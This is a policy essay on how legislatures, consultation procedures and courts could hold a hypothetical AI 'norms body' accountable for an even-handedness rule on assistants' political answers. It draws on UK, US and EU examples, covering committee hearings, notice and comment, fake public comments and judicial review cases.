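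Gill and colleagues preferred a small support unit inside Parliament and more work by the existing audit office. They feared that a new body would cost more and might seek attention by reviewing regulators that were already prominent. The chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee had warned the Lords inquiry that other committees might decide regulators were no longer their job. These worries are reasonable, but a support unit would depend on committees wanting its help, and the study found that most were unwilling to spend more time on regulators.

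The proposal's fate shows how little a committee can compel. The Department for Business and Trade sent no minister to give evidence, even though the inquiry was largely about accountability to Parliament. Bishop warned in *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform* that the government might not respond positively. The UK Government's reply was due in April 2024 and came in May, alongside its white paper *Smarter regulation* (2024). In the white paper, the government promised a register of regulators and a council where regulators and ministers could discuss strategy. It also asked regulators for evidence of how they supported economic growth.

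A general election then brought in a new government. In September 2024 its minister told the Lords that the government would consider the issues afresh, according to Hansard. She also said that the government's planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be the independent oversight body the committee had recommended.

Since then, the government has mainly strengthened ministers' own supervision of regulators. According to the UK Government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026), ministers have completed a first round of performance reviews of all key regulators and will hold these reviews twice a year. A public dashboard tracks regulators' performance. A planned bill would give a statutory basis to ministers' instructions on how to support growth, which the government calls "steers".

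The dashboard may give committees better material for their questions. But ministerial reviews are a poor substitute for hearings for a norms body, because the government is one of the parties whose positions AI assistants describe. A minister could reasonably ask why testing was late, but asking why the tariff entry was still on the list would turn the review into another private channel for pressure.

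Parliament has also struggled to organise its oversight of digital regulation. A parliamentary committee that examined the draft online safety law recommended a permanent joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise digital regulators. Baroness Kidron was still arguing for one in the September debate and said members of all parties had supported it. A more modest plan for a committee to monitor Ofcom's use of its online safety powers for two years stalled after the chair of an existing committee objected and the government withdrew its support. A statute creating a norms body could avoid such disputes by naming the committee that will oversee it.

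### Questioning the norms body

Many legislators would want to attend the norms body's hearings because they care how assistants describe their parties, so neglect would probably not be its main problem. The closest British comparisons are the Electoral Commission and the body that regulates MPs' expenses and pay. Each has a dedicated parliamentary committee, and both had been through a general hearing by March 2024. Gill and colleagues point out that MPs take a particular interest in these two regulators because MPs are among the people they regulate. Legislators asking about the even-handedness rule would likewise have a personal stake in the answers.

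Members of any party could test the body's work by asking what makes a question contested, and whether the body applied the same standard to the policies of the government and the opposition. They could also ask what proportion of test answers on taxation leaned each way, who scored them, and how often the scorers disagreed. The body's replies would help to reveal whether its list of views always included the governing party's and often left out those of its rivals.

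Other questions amount to instructions. Suppose a committee chair from the governing party reads out an AI assistant's summary of the case against tariffs and asks the head of the norms body to promise that the summary will be gone by spring. The head cannot agree without giving up the body's judgement. The example may still be worth discussing, because one bad answer can reveal a wider fault. A good reply would give the test results for tariffs as a whole, explain why the topic is on the list and offer to examine the answer under the body's ordinary procedure. The chair could then criticise that reasoning as harshly as they liked.

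A rough test of whether a legislator's question is neutral is to swap the parties. "Why did you include this position?" works equally well for any party's position, but "Why are you still giving space to our opponents?" does not. The test will miss some pressure, because a legislator can ask a neutral question about tariffs at every hearing until the body drops the topic to stop the questions. Transcripts would at least make that pattern visible.

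At every hearing, legislators should ask whether any minister, official or legislator has asked the body to change the list, and what the body did in response. If the president had privately phoned the head of the norms body to ask for a change, the head would have to disclose the call, refuse to answer in public or lie to the legislature. British parliamentary committees have already looked for this kind of influence. One found that the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, had been too ready to accommodate specific steers from ministers. Some regulators told Gill and colleagues that public scrutiny could help them resist inappropriate interference.

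### Checking secret test results

The norms body would have to keep its current test questions secret, but it could publish its method, its results for each topic and the questions it had retired. With that material, a committee could do most of its questioning in public. But somebody outside the body would have to see the current questions to check that the published results were honest.

Members could see the questions in a closed session. British committees already accept confidential evidence and private briefings, so this would need no new power. But a member could then press for a change out of public view, and the committee would have to trust every member present not to pass the questions on.

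The Treasury Committee used a better model after the 2008 financial crisis, when it placed specialist advisers inside the Financial Services Authority to review the regulator's reports on failed banks. For the even-handedness rule, the governing party and the opposition could each choose an adviser. The advisers could draw a random sample of test questions and answers, score the answers themselves and tell the committee how closely their scores matched the body's. Committee members would not need to see the questions. If the advisers disagreed along party lines, the public would learn something about how well fairness can be measured.

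The committee would still need to close some sessions, for example to discuss a company's trade secrets. It could publish who attended and the topics covered, and require members to make any request to change the rule in public. The head of the norms body would have to be willing to report anyone who broke that requirement.

### Expert staff and fixed hearings

To ask better-informed questions, committees need people who understand the subject. The Treasury Committee has more staff than other departmental committees, and some have come on loan from the regulators it oversees. Gill and colleagues credit this staffing with more frequent and better-informed scrutiny, though the committee also attracts members who care about finance. Secretariats in the European Parliament can have up to 30 people. Committees can also draw on national audit offices. Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) produced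 *Regulation overview 2023-24* (2024) to help MPs scrutinise regulators.

Extra staff cannot give members more time to read. One interviewee asked whether members and clerks could absorb the expertise already on offer, and some parliamentarians worried that a powerful secretariat would do the politicians' job. The second worry is serious for a norms body, because judging whether a list of political positions is fair is partly political. Staff could check the testing and explain it, and leave members to argue about the list. Staff on loan from the norms body or from AI companies would bring expertise but also a conflict of interest. Two or three permanent specialists would be safer, if Parliament could afford them. Baroness Kidron warned in the Lords that regulators and government face intense competition for people with AI skills.

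Fixed annual hearings would ensure that legislators ask about the body's ordinary work as well as its scandals. Gill and colleagues decided against recommending them for every regulator because they could take up more than a quarter of the evidence sessions of committees that oversee many regulators. Instead, they recommended one general hearing during each parliament, with a public explanation if a committee does not hold it. An annual hearing for a single norms body would take very little of the committee's time.

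A fixed date would also make it harder for a committee to use the routine hearing to punish an unpopular decision, although the committee could still call an extra hearing. The date should fall after the body publishes its yearly test results and well away from the weeks when it is finalising changes to the rule. Members could then criticise a decision the body had already made, with evidence in front of them, and would have less opportunity to bargain over the next draft.

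## The duty to consult and give reasons

Duties to consult and give reasons require a regulator to publish its plans, hear objections while it can still change course, and explain its final choice in a document that legislators, judges and auditors can use later. This written record matters because a committee that questions a regulator after a decision depends largely on what the regulator wrote down at the time.

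### Notice and comment in the United States

In 1946, Congress set out notice and comment, the main US procedure for making binding regulations. The section that governs it takes up about a page in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*.

If a US norms body wanted to adopt the even-handedness rule, the White House would first review the draft. The body would then publish a notice citing its legal authority and giving either the substance of the rule or a description of the issues. The legal scholar Ronald Levin notes that since 2023 agencies have also had to post a brief plain-language summary online.

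The Act does not mention the evidence behind a proposal. But courts and agencies have added many duties to what Levin calls its "relatively skeletal text". Agencies now generally have to disclose the important studies they rely on in time for people to criticize them. The norms body would therefore publish its test results, scoring method and any surveys it used to choose the main positions.

Anyone interested may then submit "written data, views, or arguments". The Act sets no minimum period, but agencies often allow 30 or 60 days. A developer might send figures on the cost of retraining its assistant, and a small political party might object that the list leaves out its position on immigration.

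Under the Act, the agency only has to consider relevant comments, but courts also expect it to answer the significant ones. Gehrke and Paz (2024), in *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, describe this as a duty to read and respond. The body could give one reply to everyone who made the same objection. If the comments led it to a rule that nobody could have foreseen from the notice, it would probably have to publish a new draft and consult again.

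The body would then publish the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule took effect. These statements are often long. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a revision of the US air-quality standard for fine particles. The agency took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

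Agencies can skip notice and comment for general policy statements and for interpretations of existing rules, or when they find "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress's audit office found that 35% of the 568 major rules published from 2003 to 2010 had no advance notice, according to Nextgov's *Are citizens' voices heard in rulemaking?* (2013). A norms body could avoid consulting on its list of contested questions by putting a one-sentence rule through the full procedure and issuing the list afterwards as "guidance". Its statute should require consultation on both the rule and the list.

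### Reasons in the EU and consultation at Ofcom

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons behind them and to refer to any proposals or opinions that the treaties call for. EU legislation usually does this in numbered paragraphs before the first article. The European Court of Justice checks that the reasoning is clear enough for the people affected to understand it and for a court to review it. For a rule that applies generally, it can be enough to describe the situation that led to it and what it is meant to achieve.

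The main difference from US practice is that Article 296 does not in itself require replies to critics. An EU norms body could explain at length why balance matters without answering the small party left off its list. It would have to consult that party only if another provision of EU law required it. The US procedure makes awkward objections harder to ignore but produces much longer documents.

British law puts more emphasis on assessing effects. Under the Communications Act 2003, Ofcom must normally publish an impact assessment for any important proposal, or explain why none is needed, and then consider what people say about the proposal. Ofcom largely chooses the form of the assessment. For codes under the Online Safety Act, it must also consult particular groups, including representatives of companies, users and children, and experts on freedom of expression. A statute for a norms body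 could similarly require it to consult political parties and civil liberties groups, not only the developers it meets regularly.

### Procedure as a way of steering agencies

In a 1987 article, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislatures use apparently neutral procedures to control agencies. As Caputo summarizes the problem, an agency may come to know more than the politicians who gave it power. Procedures such as notice and comment, a fire alarm in the terms of the previous section, reduce this advantage. The agency has to publish a notice, so it cannot present legislators with a finished policy, and the comments show them which groups object and how strongly. The delay gives legislators time to respond before the rule takes effect.

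Legislators can also influence results by deciding who has to prove what. US law makes a drug company show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but under the 1976 law on toxic chemicals, the regulator generally had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it. The statute for a norms body could require the body to prove that an assistant is slanted, or require the developer to prove that it is balanced. An identically worded even-handedness rule would be much weaker if the body had to prove slant.

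This kind of steering is compatible with independence, as is any mandate set in advance, but it can favour whoever held the majority when the statute passed. For example, if the law required the regulator to consult only parties with seats in the legislature, those parties would have an advantage over new ones for years.

Kinnard tested whether powerful legislators also get special treatment when they submit comments themselves. In its final rules, the US Securities and Exchange Commission did not cite committee chairs or members of the majority party more often than other members of Congress. The length of a comment was a better predictor of whether it was cited. This suggests that powerful legislators do not get their way through comments. It does not refute the broader argument, because citations show only that the agency paid attention, and a committee chair has other ways to apply pressure.

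### Whether comments change rules

Agencies often discuss comments without acting on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. The study found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. In Love's view, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

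In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change the substance. Agencies replied in most detail to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response.

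In a more detailed study, *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) broke environmental rules down into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. They used AI to match 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed, and checked samples of the matches by hand. The US Environmental Protection Agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5% of the others. But this may be because controversial rules both attract more comments and change more. When obligations were compared within the same rulemaking, the estimated link between comments and revisions was weaker and consistent with no effect. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed, and opposition was no more likely than support to be followed by a revision.

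Comments therefore seem to have some influence, mostly on details, and many changes have other causes. For accountability, the influence of comments matters less than whether the regulator has a good answer to serious objections, and none of these studies measured the quality of the answers.

Companies know the most about their own AI systems and could use consultation to overwhelm a regulator with technical material. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI, and found that, for a given length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. Companies still hold unpublished data about their models and users, and they can present it in private meetings that a study of comments would miss.

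### When having to justify a decision improves it

Even if no comment changes a rule, regulators might think harder about it because they expect to defend it. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports a test of this idea on 325 people, who gave their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their views to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity, giving low scores to one-sided assertions and high scores to reasoning that weighed several considerations together.

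Participants who knew the other person's politics moved their stated views in that direction. Participants who did not know, and who had not yet taken a position, reasoned in more complex and self-critical ways. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending what they had said.

Ten years later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that having to justify oneself helps only under certain conditions. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not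 improve judgement.

Notice and comment meets these conditions poorly. By the time the public responds, the staff have published a draft and have a position to defend. They also know what the president and the relevant committee chairs think about tariffs, and may simply write something those people will accept. A norms body could do better by asking for evidence before it drafts anything, and by settling its criteria for a "main position" before anyone checks which parties' views would qualify.

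These results come mainly from laboratories and may not carry over to a regulator. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) note that participants in most such experiments did not know what their evaluators considered a good way to decide. Employees usually do know, and can protect themselves by following the accepted routine even when it is a bad one. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), Brown put advertising agency staff through a simulated meeting and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasize what the people they answered to would find acceptable over what was most accurate. If the norms body filled in the same template for every rule, its staff could satisfy a reviewer without thinking any harder.

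### Cost-benefit analysis and values without prices

Many regulators must estimate a rule's costs and benefits as part of their reasons. The analysis converts the rule's effects into money so the regulator can add them up and compare them. In Southern California, for example, the regional air regulator proposed rules to shift households from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives and $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* An analyst would compare those benefits with the extra cost of equipment.

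To put a price on safety, economists estimate what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists often infer such amounts from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs.

This method works for some of the even-handedness rule's effects. A developer can estimate what it would spend on testing and retraining. Suppose the total came to $30 million a year and 100 million people used the assistants. The rule would be worth having if balanced answers were worth at least 30 cents a year to the average user. This break-even calculation shows how large the benefit would have to be, but it doesn't measure the actual benefit.

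Asking users what they would pay does not solve the problem. Some partisans would pay for an assistant that agreed with them, and rich users could outbid poor ones. A small party's claim to a fair description does not depend on how much its supporters can afford. It is also unclear which effects are benefits. If a fair summary changes someone's mind about tariffs, an analyst would have to take a side on tariffs to call that a gain or a loss.

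Sunstein's proposed AI commission would generally have to consider costs and benefits when making rules, a duty the statute would state in a sentence or two. A similar provision for a norms body should let it describe benefits it cannot value in money. Cost-benefit analysis can help the body choose the cheapest adequate way to test assistants, but it cannot establish how much political balance is worth.

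### A statement of reasons for the even-handedness rule

A good statement of reasons would separate factual claims from value judgements, so that critics know what kind of argument could rebut each one. The outline below and its thresholds are invented.

| Subject | What the norms body might claim | What evidence can test |
|---|---|---|
| What assistants do now | Several widely used assistants often urge one position when users ask about tariffs or immigration. | Most of it. Testers can put the same questions to each assistant many times, and scorers with different politics can rate the answers. |
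| What users then believe | People who receive one-sided answers move towards that side. | Most of it. Researchers can give similar users balanced or one-sided answers at random and compare their opinions then and some months later. |
| Why balance matters | People should be able to form political opinions without a widely used assistant pushing them. | Very little. Surveys can show how many people agree, but not whether they are right. |
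| What counts as a main position | A position qualifies if at least 10% of adults hold it. | Part of it. Surveys can show which positions pass, but not whether the threshold should be 5% or 10%. |

The factual claims still depend on some judgements, such as how to define "urging" and how much disagreement between scorers the body will tolerate. The body should publish these choices with the results.

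If a well-run experiment tested the second claim and found that one-sided answers had no lasting effect on opinions, the body could no longer defend the rule as a protection against persuasion. It might still argue that an assistant should not campaign to its users, whether or not the campaigning works. That is a different reason, so the body should have to state it openly and invite comments on it.

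Defining a main position would probably cause the most trouble. If more than 10% of adults believed that a common vaccine was dangerous, assistants would have to present this belief as a main position under the threshold alone. The body would need a second test to exclude factual questions on which the evidence is strong, and would have to say who judges the strength of the evidence. Tariffs raise both factual questions and questions of value. Economists can estimate what tariffs did to prices, but not whether protecting a steelworker's job is worth higher prices for everyone else. The statement could therefore require assistants to report the evidence on prices accurately and to give the main positions on whether the policy is worthwhile.

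Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to detect. If the governing party's view appeared on the list with 8% support while a rival view with 15% did not, anyone with the survey could spot the mistake. A president who wanted tariffs removed from the list could still argue that the criteria were wrong, but the body could not quietly remove them without departing from its published reasons. The statement should also set out the strongest objections to each choice, the body's replies and any dissent by its members.

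### Fake and machine-written comments

The largest known case of fake comments involved US net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them, or charging companies more for faster delivery. When the Federal Communications Commission moved to repeal the rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the New York Attorney General's office had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

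Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that a coalition of broadband companies and trade groups spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments. The coalition had hired marketing firms to collect comments from real people by offering prizes such as gift cards. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and that three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. There was also fraud on the other side, where a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, a figure from The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

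More recent cases are smaller, but it is harder to establish what happened. Before Southern California's air regulator voted on the heater rules in June 2025, a campaign run by a consultant with industry ties sent it more than 20,000 comments against the rules. One of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written. The board rejected the rules seven to five. The consultant had hired CiviClick, a firm that advertises an "AI-powered" platform. He later wrote in a sponsored article that the emails had made "a massive difference", though he had an interest in exaggerating his success. In March 2026, 22 California officials called for an investigation into the comments, which the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes as AI-generated. CiviClick's founder denies having used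 AI in this campaign.

Inflated comment counts can mislead people even without fake text. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) showed that anyone filing a comment on the US government's main portal could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to its public count. In Marcum and Haddad's test, the count for one proposal rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had already cited 500,000 comments on a federal grants proposal that had received about 164,000. In September 2026, the government stopped asking commenters on the form how many people they represented.

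In principle, large numbers of fake comments should not affect a rule. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. But large numbers attract press coverage and can worry board members, especially when a vote is close. A fake comment can also contain false evidence, such as an invented experience with an AI assistant.

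Machine-written comments are a separate problem, because a real person may use an assistant to express a sincere opinion. This could help people who write poorly or lack the time to read a long proposal. Assistants also make organized campaigns harder to spot, since they can word the same argument in thousands of ways, which defeats software that looks for near-identical text. In a consultation on the even-handedness rule, people might ask an assistant to help them comment on a rule about that assistant. If the assistant is slanted, some of the slant could end up in the comments.

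### Identity checks, citizen panels and summaries by argument

Identity checks work best before anyone submits a comment. The Southern California regulator checked afterwards, contacting 172 people whose names were on comments. Only five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. The regulator is now considering a secure portal, which could stop most impersonation. But verified people could still paste in text from a campaign, and commenters would still not be typical of the public. Checks might also deter AI company employees who have evidence against their employers. A norms body could verify anyone who claims to speak for other people and accept anonymous comments for the evidence they contain.

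A citizen panel deals with representation more directly. The body could choose 100 people at random, balanced by age, region and past vote, and give them several days to question experts. Campaigners could not flood the panel because they would not choose its members. The body's staff would not know the panel's views in advance, which is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for better judgement. The panel could advise on value questions, such as whether a position needs 5% or 10% support to count as a main one. It should not replace a survey, because a 60–40 split among 100 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Whoever writes the briefing papers can influence the outcome, so the main parties should be able to see them and object.

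For ordinary consultations, a summary by argument is the most useful of these responses to fake and mass comments. The body would list each distinct argument once, with the best evidence anyone sent for it and the body's answer. Twenty thousand copies of one objection would then get the same space as one careful letter. But a summary can hide an unusual point, such as a small party's complaint, under a general heading like "concerns about scope". If the body also published every comment, with a note of where the summary counted it, commenters could check how their points were handled.

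AI makes such summaries easier to produce, and Caputo argues that agencies could use it to process large volumes of comments. But Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI will make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, test results and version changes. A norms body would need another safeguard because its summarizing tool might come from a company whose assistants the body regulates. It could run models from competing developers on the same comments, have staff read a random sample, and publish where the summaries differed.

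## Judicial review of the regulator's rules

If someone challenges a rule in court, the reasons the norms body published with it become the main evidence. The court decides only whether the body acted lawfully, not whether it decided well. Unlike a legislative committee, a court can cancel a rule on its own authority, but it usually cannot write a replacement.

### Who can sue, and where

A developer could challenge the even-handedness rule fairly easily, because the rule governs its conduct. Users would find it harder, especially in the United States, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users had not met this test when they challenged federal officials' pressure on platforms to remove posts. Some claimed a right to hear what other people would have said,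 but the Court replied that this theory would let almost any user sue over the removal of a stranger's post.

A user who merely dislikes how an assistant now describes tariffs would probably lose on the same ground. A small party missing from the list of main positions has a more specific complaint, but it would have to show that developers would describe its views if the list changed.

If developers can sue and users cannot, judges will often hear that a rule is too strict and seldom that it is too weak. Congress could reduce this imbalance by giving parties and consumer groups an express right to sue, but it cannot waive the need for a concrete injury. British courts require only a "sufficient interest" and have often allowed campaign groups to sue. EU courts are stricter and normally require a company to show that a measure affects it directly and sets it apart from everyone else, but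 a direct effect is enough for many rules that need no further implementation.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone with a concrete injury that a court could remedy | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Anyone the rule affects directly, and in many cases individually |
| Usual deadline | Six years, but often 60 days under a specific statute | Promptly, and within three months | Two months |
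| Main test of the decision's substance | Was it arbitrary? | Was it irrational? | Did it contain a manifest error? |
| If the challenge succeeds | The court annuls the rule or returns it to the agency | The court usually annuls the rule, and can delay the effect | The court annuls the rule, and can keep its effects for a time |

In the United States, challenges to a regulator's rules start in a district court by default, but Congress often sends them straight to an appeals court with a short deadline. Recent rulings have made deadlines for suing less final. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees, because the six-year limit runs from when the plaintiff was injured. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court held that district courts in enforcement cases can generally decide for themselves whether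 an agency has read a statute correctly, even after the deadline for challenging the agency's order. A new AI company could therefore challenge parts of the even-handedness rule years after others had accepted it.

### Three tests for a bad decision

US courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, they check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence, responded to serious objections and explained how the facts supported its choice.

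The British test of irrationality comes from a 1947 case about a town that banned children from cinemas on Sundays. The court upheld the ban and said it would intervene only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Modern judges also look for serious flaws in the reasoning, such as a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence. But British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so unless the regulator's own statute requires reasons, a challenger may have less reasoning to examine for flaws.

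EU courts look for a "manifest error of assessment" when a decision involves complex technical or economic judgements. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the European Court of Justice said that judges applying this test must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion.

Two British broadcasting cases show how judges handle a rule about political balance. Ofcom requires broadcasters to treat major political controversies with "due impartiality". It fined RT, a Russian state-funded channel, £200,000 over seven programmes in 2018, several of them about the war in Syria or the poisoning of a former spy in Salisbury. The High Court and the Court of Appeal rejected RT's argument that the penalty violated its freedom of expression, and left most of the assessment of balance to Ofcom. But in 2025 the High Court overturned Ofcom's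 findings against GB News over programmes presented by a serving politician. The court held that Ofcom had misread its own code by applying a restriction on news programmes to current affairs programmes.

A norms body could expect similar treatment in Britain. Judges would probably accept its view that an answer about tariffs was slanted, but would probably reject a penalty for an answer the rule did not cover.

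### State Farm and the missing airbags

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) is the leading American example of a court overturning a regulator's decision because the reasons for it were poor. In 1977 the US government had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. It expected the standard to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

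After Ronald Reagan became president, the road safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. Carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in almost every new car, and most would be easy to detach. The agency thought many drivers would leave them detached, so it could no longer justify a cost of about $1 billion. State Farm, an insurer, sued.

The Supreme Court unanimously found a gap in this reasoning. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it had itself described as effective, but it had not discussed that option. The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so inertia might increase its use.

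The Court sent the question back to the government rather than ordering it to require airbags. In 1984 the transport secretary issued a new rule that would phase in automatic restraints unless enough states made seat belts compulsory. The justices who dissented on automatic seat belts thought a new administration could reasonably reassess costs and benefits. The majority did not forbid such changes but required agencies to explain them. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency must acknowledge a change in policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one.

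Suppose a new president appoints members who take tariffs off the list of contested questions. Under *State Farm*, they would have to explain why tariffs no longer met the body's criteria, or why the criteria should change, and address evidence that the public was still divided. They would also have to consider obvious alternatives, such as keeping tariffs on the list but requiring assistants to report the evidence on prices.

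### The reasons given at the time

American courts judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not by reasons its lawyers offer later. This principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other investors. The commission based its refusal on principles that it said courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that earlier cases did not support the refusal and declined to look for another justification.

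The commission then made the same decision again, this time relying on its own experience of reorganizations. The Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers did not get the shares, although their challenge had led the commission to give a better explanation.

*Chenery* would prevent a norms body from defending a rule in court on grounds it did not give when it adopted the rule. If the body had justified a rule by claiming that one-sided answers shift people's opinions, and an experiment undermined that claim, its lawyers could not argue instead that assistants should never campaign.

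The principle also normally limits judges to the administrative record, the material that the agency had before it when it decided. A phone call from the president to the chair about tariffs would probably not appear there. Courts will look further if challengers make a strong showing of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights, did not match what the record showed about how the decision was made. But courts usually won't help challengers look for a hidden reason without some sign that one exists.

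Secret test questions create a different problem. A court struck down a US consumer safety commission's rule on window cords partly because the commission had relied on a database of injuries to children without disclosing the incident reports behind it. According to the law blog *Notice & Comment*, the commission supplied only about a third of the reports, heavily redacted, long after the rulemaking had ended. The court also found that the commission had used the prices of ready-made blinds to estimate the cost of custom ones.

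A norms body that justified its rule with test results but withheld all the test questions could lose in the same way. To avoid this, it could base the rule on an older set of questions, publish that set in full, and keep only the current questions secret for use in enforcement. If a penalty depended on the current questions, a judge could let the challenger's lawyers and experts see them under a confidentiality order.

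### Annulment or return

When an American court finds a fault in a rule, it can annul the rule or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. Judges weigh how serious the fault is against the disruption that annulment would cause. They are more likely to send a rule back if it lacks an explanation that the agency can probably supply, and more likely to annul it if it falls outside the agency's powers.

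If the norms body failed to answer a developer's figures on retraining costs, it would make sense for the court to return the rule to the body, because the answer might not change anything. But if the body had kept a rival party off its list shortly before an election, leaving the list in force for another year would let the harm continue. The court could annul the list and leave the rest of the rule standing, provided the rule could work without it.

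If a court annulled a rule, AI models would not immediately return to the answers they gave before it. Developers might have trained their models to follow the rule, and some might keep that behaviour because retraining costs money.

### What the statute lets the body decide

For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if the reading was reasonable, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

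Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to require what is "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within that grant and reasoned properly. If a statute told the norms body to regulate answers to "contested political questions" without further instruction, judges would decide what the phrase covered. If it told the body to define the phrase using published evidence of public disagreement, the body would keep most of the discretion over its meaning. *Loper Bright* also weakens one form of presidential control, because the attorney general's reading of the phrase does not bind judges, even if it binds the body's lawyers.

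In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how much of its power Congress may delegate to an agency. The Federal Communications Commission charges telephone companies to fund cheaper services for poor and rural customers, and a conservative group argued that Congress had in effect given it the power to tax. The Court disagreed, six to three. It kept the long-standing rule that Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and found that the statute gave enough guidance by describing which services to support and for whom.

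The only year in which the Court has struck down statutes for lacking such a principle is 1935. One of those statutes had let the president approve "codes of fair competition", so a statute that only told the regulator to make AI systems "fair" would be risky. A definition like the one in the even-handedness rule, with criteria for main positions, would be much safer. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court also allowed a private company to help run the fund because the commission kept the final say. A statute that automatically turned a private board's AI standards into law would be harder to defend.

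Other recent rulings differ in how much freedom they give agencies. In *Seven County* (2025), the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope of environmental studies. But it has also required clear authorization from Congress for policies of great economic or political importance, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) it held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the agency seeks civil penalties. Caputo sees a common aim in these cases of putting power where the public can see who holds it. The cases suggest that judges would probably give the norms body some latitude on testing methods but less on the reach of its statute, and that it might have to prove some violations to a jury.

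A rule can be too vague even if the statute behind it is valid. Companies must be able to tell what the law forbids, and courts are stricter about this when a rule affects speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two television networks because the communications regulator had not warned them that brief nudity or a single swear word could count as indecent. A rule telling AI developers to "treat political questions fairly" would be open to the same objection. Publishing a list of topics, a numerical threshold and sample answers would help the AI regulator answer that objection, but it would still need to explain how developers could predict their scores on questions they had never seen.

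### Free speech and the right balance

In the United States, the even-handedness rule's most serious legal problem is the First Amendment. Texas had barred large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed can be protected expression, and that Texas could not override a platform's choices merely to improve the balance of opinions, which was the state's main justification for the law. The Court returned the case for further analysis instead of striking the law down. A norms body that ordered an assistant to add the case for tariffs would have almost the same justification as Texas.

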